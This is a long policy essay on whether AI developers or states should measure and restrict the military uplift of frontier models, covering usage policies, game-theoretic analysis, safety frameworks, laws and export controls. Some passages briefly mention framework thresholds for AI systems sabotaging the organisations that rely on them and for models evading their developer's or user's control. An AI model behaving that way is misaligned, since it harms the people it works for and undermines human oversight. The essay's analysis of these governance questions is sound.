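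The conclusion that a developer must restrict a model depends on the premises about foresight, control and responsibility together. A company has no duty to prevent a harm it could not have anticipated or had no means of stopping. But it cannot avoid this duty by declining to test, because the UN principles expect it to look for likely harms. This part of the argument bears most directly on military uplift because it makes measurement an obligation. The company may be able to meet its duty by limiting the customers, monitoring use or alerting officials rather than withholding the model, depending on how severe and how reversible the harm would be.

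The claim that a developer may override a state's contrary judgment is much harder to defend. Once officials have examined the same evidence, it no longer matters that the company saw it first or could act sooner. The company's knowledge of how the model fails still matters if officials have misunderstood the technology, as does its responsibility for harm if they have approved a grave abuse. Even then, under the UN principles, companies should obey applicable law and, when it conflicts with human rights, honour those rights as far as they can. The principles therefore leave room for protest, litigation and lawful withdrawal, but they do not support secretly weakening a model that the company has already delivered.

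If a government prohibits the export of a model, none of the four premises gives a developer the right to export it anyway, even if the developer considers the danger small. If the government instead wants a use that the developer considers dangerous, the developer can refuse, and the government can look for another supplier. The refusal effectively overrides the government only if no other supplier can provide the capability in time.

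In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) claims no right to override operational decisions and says that Anthropic's limits concern only "high-level usage areas". This distinction is useful but not sharp, because a general ban on fully autonomous weapons rules out, in advance, every operation that would need one.

### What companies have claimed for themselves

Google made the best-known pledge. In June 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons, defined as technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google also said in the principles that it would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and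 search and rescue.

Google removed the list in February 2025. In the accompanying post, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, cited global competition for AI leadership. They wrote that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. The revised principles promise human oversight, due diligence and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but they do not exclude any application by name. More specific limits now depend on contracts, such as the agreement for classified work that allows any lawful government purpose.

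Until January 2024, OpenAI had the broadest ban. Its usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. The company then rewrote the policies in a version it described as clearer, which dropped the ban on military use but still prohibited customers from developing or using weapons. A revision in October 2025 prohibited the development, procurement and use of weapons, including conventional ones, and required OpenAI's approval for national security and intelligence work. Such approval can be broad, as in 2026, when the company agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks.

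Anthropic does military work but sets two limits on it. Amodei writes that it was the first leading AI company to deploy models on the US government's classified networks, and that the Defense Department uses them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because of their reliability, and accepts that they may one day prove critical to national defence. Better engineering could remove that objection. He objects to mass domestic surveillance on the grounds of democratic values, a concern that better engineering would make more pressing. Like Rozenshtein, he thinks the law has not caught up with AI, which can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

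Anthropic's rules are much stricter for ordinary customers. An earlier version of its policy covered weapons under a heading about illegal or highly regulated goods, but the version in force since 12 November 2026 gives them their own section. That section bans the design of weapons, software for targeting or fire control, and the arming of drones, and a separate section bans battlefield management. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of the changes clarify existing rules and that they draw on misuse the company observed over the past year, including in weapons development. The policy also allows Anthropic to agree different terms with certain government customers if the safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment", so the company decides which governments may do what it forbids everyone else to do.

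These use restrictions are evidence that developers claim the freedom to restrict, and Anthropic at least has used that freedom to its own detriment. They are weaker evidence that developers accept a duty to restrict, because a company that believed it had such a duty would need to explain what had changed before it abandoned a limit. Google did give an explanation, but it was a view about international rivalry, a subject on which supporters of state judgment think companies have no special competence.

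### Private power

Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies are taking over decisions that belong to the public. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with quantifying a risk, and that society must decide how much risk to accept. On this view, a developer oversteps its role if it sets the limit on uplift as well as measuring it.

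The objection is serious, but it applies to releases as well as refusals. The Pentagon complains that Anthropic's limits are too strict, whereas Khlaaf and Myers West worry chiefly that developers set safety standards too low to speed up military adoption. Their argument counts more against letting a company certify its own product as safe enough for war than against a temporary refusal that leaves the final decision to a public body.

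Starr's own practice suggests a compromise. He recommended an upper limit for the risk from nuclear power, about 100 deaths a year per million people, but left its adoption to public institutions. A developer could propose an uplift threshold, publish its reasoning and follow the threshold until a legislature or regulator chooses another. It could also give customers and affected people a way to challenge its decisions, as the UN principles recommend, although voters still could not remove the people making those decisions.

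### Military expertise

A company that has never planned a military campaign may restrict the wrong things. In Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails*, Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, says, for example, that safeguards that discourage users from killing people make little sense in an organisation that must sometimes kill. She adds that office systems and command systems will need different safeguards.

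Eoyang still thinks the military should keep some of them. A model trained on the layout of military networks could help a disgruntled novice find weaknesses that Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA secrets in 2013, took years to learn about. She wants officials and AI companies to work out together which requests a model should block and which it should report to a commander. The July 2025 contracts already provide for some of that cooperation by having the two sides share information with each other. Amodei says that Anthropic also offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, but that the Pentagon did not accept.

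Developers' limited expertise is a reason for them to seek help before they restrict a military customer. It matters less when the customer is an unknown group trying to arm a drone. It matters most when developers estimate the size of the uplift, because a company without access to classified information may know exactly what its model can do and still be wrong about how much it adds to existing capabilities.

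### Uneven rules and replacement

If each developer sets its own limits, the same request may succeed with one model and fail with another. Commanders would have to plan around the differences, and hostile users would look for the most permissive supplier. Developers can reduce this problem by sharing what they find. Anthropic says it published its misuse cases partly so that other companies could recognise the same patterns. But sharing is voluntary and cannot bind a company that prefers to sell. This objection is therefore a good argument for a common legal minimum, but not for going without limits until one exists, since that would make every developer as permissive as the most permissive one.

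A more serious difficulty is that the state can replace a developer that refuses. Constantin reports that, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, 90% of the department's classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic by September 2026. The official had an interest in making the change look easy, and the figure does not show whether the new models perform as well. Even so, it suggests that Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of much for long. Amodei had also promised to help make the transition smooth, which protected operations in progress but gave up some of the company's leverage.

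One reply is that a company remains responsible for what it does even if somebody else would have done it. That may justify a refusal, but it does not protect anyone from what a replacement supplier does. Under the UN principles, a company should assess what harm its departure might cause before leaving a customer. Lepora and Goodin similarly allow that a complicit choice can sometimes be the best one available. A careful supplier might therefore do more good by staying, if it can still influence how the customer uses the model.

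Replacement matters less when a developer is well ahead. If only one company has a model with a dangerous new ability, withholding it can delay everyone's access and may give officials time to examine it. Even then, competition weakens the incentive to wait, because each company has reason to fear that a rival will release first.

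## Why two responsible parties may both fail to act

If both arguments are partly right, a government and a developer each have good reason to assess a model's military uplift. Yet neither may do so, because each can avoid the work by leaving it to the other. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. A related result, the unilateralist's curse, explains the opposite error, in which one party acts when everyone should have held back.

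### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a group in which a single volunteer can provide something that benefits everyone. It connects this situation with "diffusion of responsibility", the psychologists' term for each bystander at an emergency leaving it to the others to help.

Suppose each of *n* parties gains *b* if at least one of them acts, and nothing otherwise. Any party that acts gives up *c*, which is smaller than *b*. The parties choose at the same time, without knowing what the others will do. A party is better off acting only if no one else does, so neither choice is always best.

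The group does well if exactly one party acts and the rest rely on it. No one then has a reason to change course. But there are *n* such arrangements, one for each possible volunteer, and Diekmann (1993) notes that the parties usually cannot reach one without coordination. If nothing singles anyone out, the symmetric solution is for each party to hold back with the same probability, *q*. A party that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A party that holds back gets *b* unless all the others hold back too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*−1). Each party will randomise only if the two choices are worth the same:

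*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))

The probability that nobody acts is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If the burden of acting is half the benefit it brings each party, two parties will each hold back half the time, and neither will act in 25% of cases. With four parties, each holds back 79% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to about 40%. Adding parties makes the outcome worse because each relies more on the others.

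| Cost as a share of benefit (*c*/*b*) | Nobody acts, two parties | Four parties | Ten parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 74% | 78% |

The parties gain nothing on average by holding back, since each gets *b* − *c*, the same as it would get by acting every time.

The effect of group size holds under some changes to the game. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom 2012) finds it even when several parties volunteer and only one of them has to do the work. But *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha 2020) shows that if people dislike unknown odds, a large enough group will always include someone who volunteers. Guha's result offers little reassurance here, because only a few developers and agencies could assess an advanced model, and in small groups the chance that nobody volunteers can still rise with group size.

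### Who pays for an assessment and who gains

Assessing military uplift takes weapons specialists, computing time and, for a classified baseline, staff with clearances. Acting on a bad result may be a larger burden on the company than the assessment itself. Recent safety measures give an idea of the scale, although none of them concerned conventional military capability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). An assessment can also burden a government if it delays a model that the government's own forces want.

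The benefits go mostly to people who bear none of this burden, such as soldiers and civilians who might face a better-armed enemy. Rival developers also benefit, because a finding about one model is a warning about similar ones. The developer that did the work gets only a small part of the gain, perhaps by avoiding a scandal, so it may lose more by doing the work than it gains. In that case the volunteer's dilemma no longer describes its position, because it would be better off not acting even if it knew that nobody else would.

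Competition makes inaction more likely. A developer can lose customers with each week of delay, which raises *c*, the cost of acting. If that cost rises from half of the benefit to four-fifths, the chance that neither of two parties acts rises from 25% to 64%. Competition also adds parties. With four parties at the higher cost, the chance that none of them acts is 74%.

When assessment is a greater burden for one party than the other, the party with the smaller burden can be less likely to act. Suppose the burden equals 80% of the benefit for a developer but only 20% for the government. In the mixed equilibrium, each side holds back just often enough to leave the other indifferent between assessing and holding back, so the government holds back 80% of the time and the developer 20%. This is a poor forecast of what real organisations would do, because such an obvious difference could help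 them agree on who should go first. But it shows that a capable assessor may fail to act even when its burden is small.

### The opposite error

In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone waits for someone else to do something useful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects all the others. Even if every member cares only about the common good, the step will happen too often when each relies on personal judgment, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have overpaid because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

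Suppose five developers have similar models that are too dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With ten developers it would be 65%. If publication required three of the five to agree, the chance of a mistaken release would fall below 1%. But a vote would add little if all five relied on the same flawed test, because they would tend to be wrong together.

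The curse applies most directly to publishing a model's weights, which one developer can do alone and which can't be reversed. It applies less well to refusing a customer, who can often go elsewhere. Vetoes create the reverse problem, because one mistaken party can block a harmless model. If five agencies can each block a model, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless one dangerous, they will block about 41% of harmless models.

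Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which people give weight to the group's judgment before acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* reasonably objects that history does not clearly support this principle, as Bostrom and his co-authors concede. Deferring to others can suppress good ideas as well as bad ones, but it is easier to defend for irreversible steps such as publishing a model's weights.

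### What developers say they will do if rivals are careless

Both Anthropic and OpenAI take competitors into account in their developer frameworks. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company replaced that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective July) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally".

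An appendix sets out what it will do in three situations:

- If it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay as needed until it at least matches their safeguards.
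- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when restraint would most hurt a developer's competitive position. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If it decides to go ahead largely because others pose similar risks anyway, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must explicitly approve the risk report. The report must also discuss competitors' capabilities and safeguards. The company has therefore promised to explain its decision in this case, but not to adopt any particular restriction.

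Military uplift would not trigger the commitments that require delay. "Highly capable" refers to the automation of research. The policy lists weapons development among the fields where this could threaten international security, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said in November that it had met this threshold on the basis of expected future models, but it did not consider its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to have met it. Whether the first commitment already applies could therefore depend on how soon "imminently" means.

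OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a more direct concession to competition. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI says it may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. These conditions make it harder to use a rival's behaviour as an excuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may not last.

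These clauses describe a different problem from the volunteer's dilemma, in which a party holds back because it expects someone else to act. Under the frameworks, a company may relax because it expects other companies not to act. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, since each party would restrict its model if it could be sure that the others would too. Measuring uplift is closer to the volunteer's dilemma because one good assessment, if shared, can inform everybody. Restricting a capability that several companies already sell is an assurance problem, which one party acting alone cannot solve.

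### Where states and companies depart from the games

The volunteer's dilemma assumes that each party is free to do nothing, whereas real companies have some legal duties. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices align with Californian and European rules, and exporters must work out whether their products need a licence. If the penalty for inaction is larger than *c*, a party does better by acting, whatever it expects the others to do. But this applies only to the capabilities a duty covers, and existing duties leave out much of conventional military capability.

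The parties can also talk to each other, which should make it easier to choose a volunteer. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed with staff in September whether rival laboratories could coordinate a voluntary pause. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared safety standards. Part of the reasoning is that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

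Developers and states find it harder to talk when the assessment is secret. A ministry may be unable to tell a developer what it found, or even that it assessed the model. The developer may then assume that officials are dealing with any risk, while officials assume that the developer would have warned them of anything serious.

If the parties can see what the others do, they also have to decide when to act. Weesie (1994) treats this as a choice of how long to wait in the hope that someone else will volunteer (*Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*). An AI model's release date may arrive while the developer and the state are still waiting for each other to act.

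Developers and agencies deal with each other again whenever a new model appears, so they can reward good conduct and remember bad conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He has an obvious stake in this account, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would offset some of the burden of acting. Repeated dealings can also do harm, because a ministry may learn that it never has to test if the developer always does.

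The assumption that one volunteer is enough is perhaps the least realistic. A developer can test its model but lacks the classified baseline, while a ministry has the baseline but may lack the model. If each did its part independently half the time, a complete assessment would happen in only a quarter of cases, whereas in the two-party game someone acts in three-quarters of them. (The incentives would change as well, so this is only an illustration.)

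### Naming who goes first

The most useful remedy for the volunteer's dilemma is to give a named party the duty to act first. If everyone knows that the developer must assess the model, the other parties can rely on it to do so, and the developer knows that nobody else will. The developer will then do the assessment without enforcement as long as its benefit from doing so exceeds the cost. If competition has pushed the cost above the benefit, the law needs to impose a penalty larger than the difference.

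The developer is the natural choice to measure uplift because it has the model before anyone else. It should have to report the results to a named authority by a set date. That authority needs its own deadline for comparing them with the classified baseline, and a rule for what happens if it doesn't answer. Otherwise, both parties may still fail to act once the results are reported.

A developer also has a commercial reason to find little uplift, and once developers are responsible for assessing it, officials may stop doing their own checks. Outside evaluators can reduce both risks. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators who have similar access to employees. Governments could also lower the cost of assessment by supplying test ranges and specialists.

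Restriction requires a rule that binds all developers of comparable models at once. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed common limits on development, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to the limit in a naive comparison. A common limit on military uplift would be even harder to define, because uplift varies with the user and the task.

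Anthropic's policy concludes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided which safety arguments were adequate. It adds that countries should harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. A developer that holds this view can still reasonably argue that it should make the first assessment, but it has largely conceded that someone else should set the limit.

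## What developer frameworks and state controls cover

Giving one party the duty to assess first works only for capabilities that its rules cover. As of December 2026, the developer frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all cover biological and chemical weapons, and three of them cover cyberattacks. None requires a test of conventional military capability. State rules cover conventional weapons, but they mostly address whether a weapon is lawful and reliable, or who may buy it, not how much a general-purpose model adds to military capability.

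### What four developers promise to test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, has thresholds for four dangers. One is helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another is helping well-funded teams invent new ones. A third is AI systems that might sabotage the organisations that rely on them. The fourth is automated research, which Anthropic so far tests only for AI research and not for weapons development, partly because AI research is easier to assess and partly because a model that automated it could soon lead to the other dangers. That order of priority is reasonable for research, but even if Anthropic began testing weapons development, the threshold would not cover an army's use of a model to plan an attack, because that isn't research.

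An older version of Anthropic's policy came closer to measuring military uplift. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The current policy has no equivalent threshold. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is set for a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and none of its thresholds mentions nuclear weapons.

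OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has three "tracked categories", which the company measures whenever it deploys a covered model: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological weapons are only a "research category", for which OpenAI promises to study the threat and develop tests. The rewrite OpenAI announced in August may not widen this list. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the planned changes, which concern monitoring, alignment and security during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has the same three categories.

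On 7 August OpenAI determined that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and kept many training and testing jobs on hold until they met a stricter security standard. A model equally good at planning a military campaign would not have triggered these measures, because that capability is not on the list.

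Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the third version, which added a level for harmful manipulation and expanded the rules for models that speed up AI research. The framework also has levels for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none for conventional weapons. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added lower warning levels in some domains so that the company can spot less extreme risks sooner.

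Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also from April 2026, comes closest to covering conventional warfare. It requires tests for chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. It also lists emerging risks, one of which, "physical autonomy", includes AI that plans and coordinates large operations with drone swarms. Meta considers the available tests too immature to make this a formal category. It suggests starting with a simple simulated task, such as flying a drone from down the street and landing it on a particular piece of furniture. A model that failed would need no further testing.

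Even this test would reveal little about how much a model could help an army. Meta might use only publicly available control software, on the assumption that anyone with very effective private software could probably build a specialised model or run the operation manually. Armies are among the most likely owners of such software. The sample scenario also assumes no meaningful human supervision of the machines after the first instruction, so it leaves out a commander who uses a model to plan each attack and approves every step. Another change in the same document could matter more. Meta now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, rather than whether it would "uniquely enable" one. A model could contribute substantially to an army's attack even though the army would almost always have other ways to plan it.

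### Conventional weapons and OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta, whose earlier framework partly inspired this list, uses the same criteria but does not list measurability separately. Whether a risk from conventional weapons meets these criteria depends on the case. For example, an armed group could use a model to build and coordinate several hundred cheap drones and attack a crowded city, or a foreign army could use a model to plan its offensives faster.

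Both cases are plausible, because it is easy to see how the model's help could lead to many deaths. The drone attack is also fairly measurable, since testers can check whether the software guides simulated drones to their targets. Battle planning is harder to measure. Experienced officers can time a staff and grade its plans, but OpenAI wants tests that "closely track" the potential for severe harm. Whether a better plan kills more people depends on the enemy, the terrain and the ammunition supply.

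OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A war between two armies easily reaches that level. OpenAI could exclude a drone attack that killed two hundred people from its framework, even if the group responsible could not have carried out any such attack without the model.

OpenAI calls a risk net new if the outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with existing tools but without frontier AI. It gives the tools available in 2021 as an example baseline. Armies could already plan and carry out deadly offensives in 2021, so the second case seems to fail the test if it is described only in those terms. The description may also include the scale of the outcome, who brings it about and how much it costs, so the person who writes it largely decides the result. For example, "an army captures a port" is not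 new, but "a militia with no trained staff captures a port" might be, and so might "an army plans ten such operations at once for the price of one".

OpenAI seems to interpret the criterion broadly for cyberattacks. It tracks cybersecurity as a category even though skilled hackers were breaking into well-defended networks long before 2021. A model reaches the "high" threshold if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of existing operations. By the same interpretation, a model that removed a shortage of trained staff officers would also count. There is no obvious reason why volume and cost should make an old kind of harm new in cybersecurity but not in military staff work.

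Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. A staff that needed 48 hours to plan an operation in 2021 might need 20 hours with a model that anyone can download today and four hours with a new model. The new model would save 44 hours compared with 2021, but 16 compared with what the staff could already use. Meta uses both baselines in one document. Its net-new criterion compares a model with a hypothetical world without general-purpose AI, while under its definition of an uplift study, the control group has access to existing AI models.

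The last criterion requires that the harm be felt immediately or have no feasible remedy. Deaths in a drone attack or an offensive are immediate. When the balance between two armies changes gradually, the weaker side has time to buy air defences, find allies or adopt the same model. If the assessment is of that change in the balance, battle planning probably also fails this criterion.

The drone attack may therefore be too small for OpenAI's list, and the army's offensive may not be new enough. The criteria make it easy to leave out conventional weapons but do not require it. An attack with thousands of casualties, by a group that could not have organised one before, would meet all five criteria.

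### What outside analysts have found

The most detailed outside study covers only OpenAI. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used affordance analysis, which sorts each passage by whether it requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action. They compared the results with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of risks from the research literature, and found that OpenAI requests evaluation of only a small minority of these risks. Lethal autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives are among those left out. They also concluded that the framework allows the chief executive to deploy very dangerous capabilities. The framework's wording partly supports this conclusion, because OpenAI's leaders may reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, although a board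 committee oversees their decisions.

The finding about weapons is sound, but the low share of risks covered is weaker evidence than it looks, because the repository includes many harms, such as unfair treatment and misinformation, that nobody would expect in a policy about mass casualties. The study also depends on the repository's categories. The researchers could notice that autonomous weapons and explosives were missing because both are listed there. An analyst working from a list of weapons would have no reason to look for faster battle planning, since it is not a weapon.

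In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR compared passages on the same subjects from a dozen developers' policies. The dangerous capabilities that recur are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, so OpenAI is not alone in omitting military uplift as a category.

### Safety laws for developers

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems that people supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A general-purpose model that a company sells to everyone is therefore still covered, even if some of the buyers are soldiers. Developers of the most capable models must assess "systemic risks", and they can show that they have done so by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Those who sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological,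 radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public security. Of all these rules, this requirement comes closest to making developers consider battle planning, but the developer initially decides whether the risk is systemic.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian rules, covers only the same four risks. Its threshold for severity is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The drone attack that killed two hundred people would meet this threshold, but OpenAI would have no category in which to assess it unless the model carried it out autonomously. The company also says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified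 setting. This is partly true of conventional warfare too, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to comply with it. Commitments that were voluntary are now legally binding, though developers still decide most of what they contain. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight. This definition excludes a conventional attack that human officers plan with a model's help. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

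New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The original version covered harm from the same four classes of weapon and from crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. Hochul signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, so it does not separately cover conventional military capability.

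Britain has no comparable law. The AI Security Institute's published work on misuse has concentrated on cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. The Ministry of Defence has rules for dependable AI, known as JSP 936, but they apply to systems the ministry itself develops or uses.

China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer certain generative AI services to the public. The assessments mostly concern content, and the rules do not cover services that the public in mainland China cannot use. In September 2025, a national standards committee published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which lists the uncontrolled spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk. Missiles do not appear on the Western lists of required tests. But the framework is guidance, and its warning about spreading knowledge does not require anyone to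 measure how much a model would add to a foreign army's capability.

### What states ask about their own weapons

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Lawyers disagree about whether planning software counts as a means or method of warfare. Even if it does, the review is about legality, so a model that made every lawful attack three times as fast could pass without anyone recording the gain.

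The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 adds tests for autonomous weapons and requires senior officials to approve certain systems before development and again before the armed forces field them. These officials consider whether the weapon will work as commanders expect and whether it meets the directive's standard of human judgment. The directive does not cover unarmed software that helps a staff write its plans, or products that American companies sell to foreign forces for their own use.

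These reviews also come too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model. A ministry reviews a system that it wants to acquire, and by then the underlying model may have been on sale for a year.

### Export controls after the AI Diffusion Rule

On 15 January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set new limits on chip exports and added the weights of some advanced models to the export control list. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to most countries. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

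The rule would have required officials to review some important decisions, but it would not have measured military uplift. Its threshold was training compute, which is at best a rough guide to what a model can do for an army. It covered transfers of weights, so it would not normally have applied to a foreign officer using a model over the internet while the weights stayed on a server in the United States. The compute threshold remains in use elsewhere. California uses 10^26 operations to decide which models its law covers, and Meta uses the same number as one of two ways to identify a frontier model.

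Since the rescission, US export controls on models have depended mainly on who the customer is and what the model will be used for. A company may need a licence if the recipient is on a government list, or if the company knows that the product will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in certain countries. Further controls apply to military users in China and some other countries, although many of these cover only listed products. Hands-on help with a foreign force's weapons or training may also require permission under ITAR. Officials can consider military uplift when they review a licence application or write to a particular company, but companies do not have to measure that uplift before deciding whether to apply.

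### Who must assess what

The rules overlap for some capabilities and miss others, so the table lists each capability separately. "Must" covers both legal duties and a developer's published promises.

| Capability | Developer frameworks | Safety laws and codes | Defence and export rules | Must anyone measure uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | All four require tests | EU code, California | Treaty bans, export lists | Yes, the developer |
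| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Google has a threshold; OpenAI and Meta are still studying the risk | EU code, California | Export lists, secrecy laws | Yes, but only some developers |
| Cyberattacks | Google, OpenAI and Meta require tests | EU code; California if the model acts without human oversight | Voluntary classified testing in the US | Yes, most developers |
| Weapons research | Anthropic names it but does not test it | Not named | Licences for military technical data | No |
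| Drone swarms | Meta lists them as an emerging risk | California if the model acts without human oversight | Legal review and approvals for a state's own weapons | No, although a ministry must test its own weapons |
| Battle planning by the developer's own armed forces | Not covered | Not named | The ministry's tests as a buyer | No, although the buyer may choose to |
| Battle planning by a foreign user | Not covered | Not named | Checks on the product, customer and purpose | No |

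The capability in the bottom row is the clearest responsibility gap, because neither developer frameworks nor state controls require anyone to assess it. Weapons research is another gap, at least until Anthropic extends its tests.

### A foreign brigade and a general-purpose model

Suppose a Californian company releases a general-purpose model through the cloud. A brigade in a country that is neither a close US ally nor under sanctions uses it to compare routes, allocate ammunition and draft orders. This cuts the time its staff need to plan an attack from two days to four hours.

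Before releasing a model, a company tests under its own framework whether the model can help with pathogens or cyberattacks, and whether it shows signs of being able to automate AI research. Meta may eventually also test whether its models can fly a drone. No framework requires a company to test whether a model can produce a military plan when given a map and an enemy force. Californian law requires the company to publish its approach to catastrophic risks, but these do not include help with military planning. A company that sells in Europe and has signed the code of practice should also consider whether there are other risks to public security. It may decide in good faith that helping a distant brigade plan faster has too little effect on Europe to be a systemic risk.

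At the sale, the company works out which export rules cover its product and checks the customer's name. The brigade is not on any list, and the company does not know of any prohibited purpose. It may not know that the customer is a brigade, because an officer can open an account with a civilian address. No official receives a licence application, so nobody in Washington is asked to compare the four hours with the two days.

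The foreign ministry's lawyers could review whether the brigade can use the software lawfully, but they would have no reason to send their answer to anyone in California. The Pentagon's directive doesn't apply. American intelligence officers might notice that the brigade has become faster, but only after the fact, and they might not know why.

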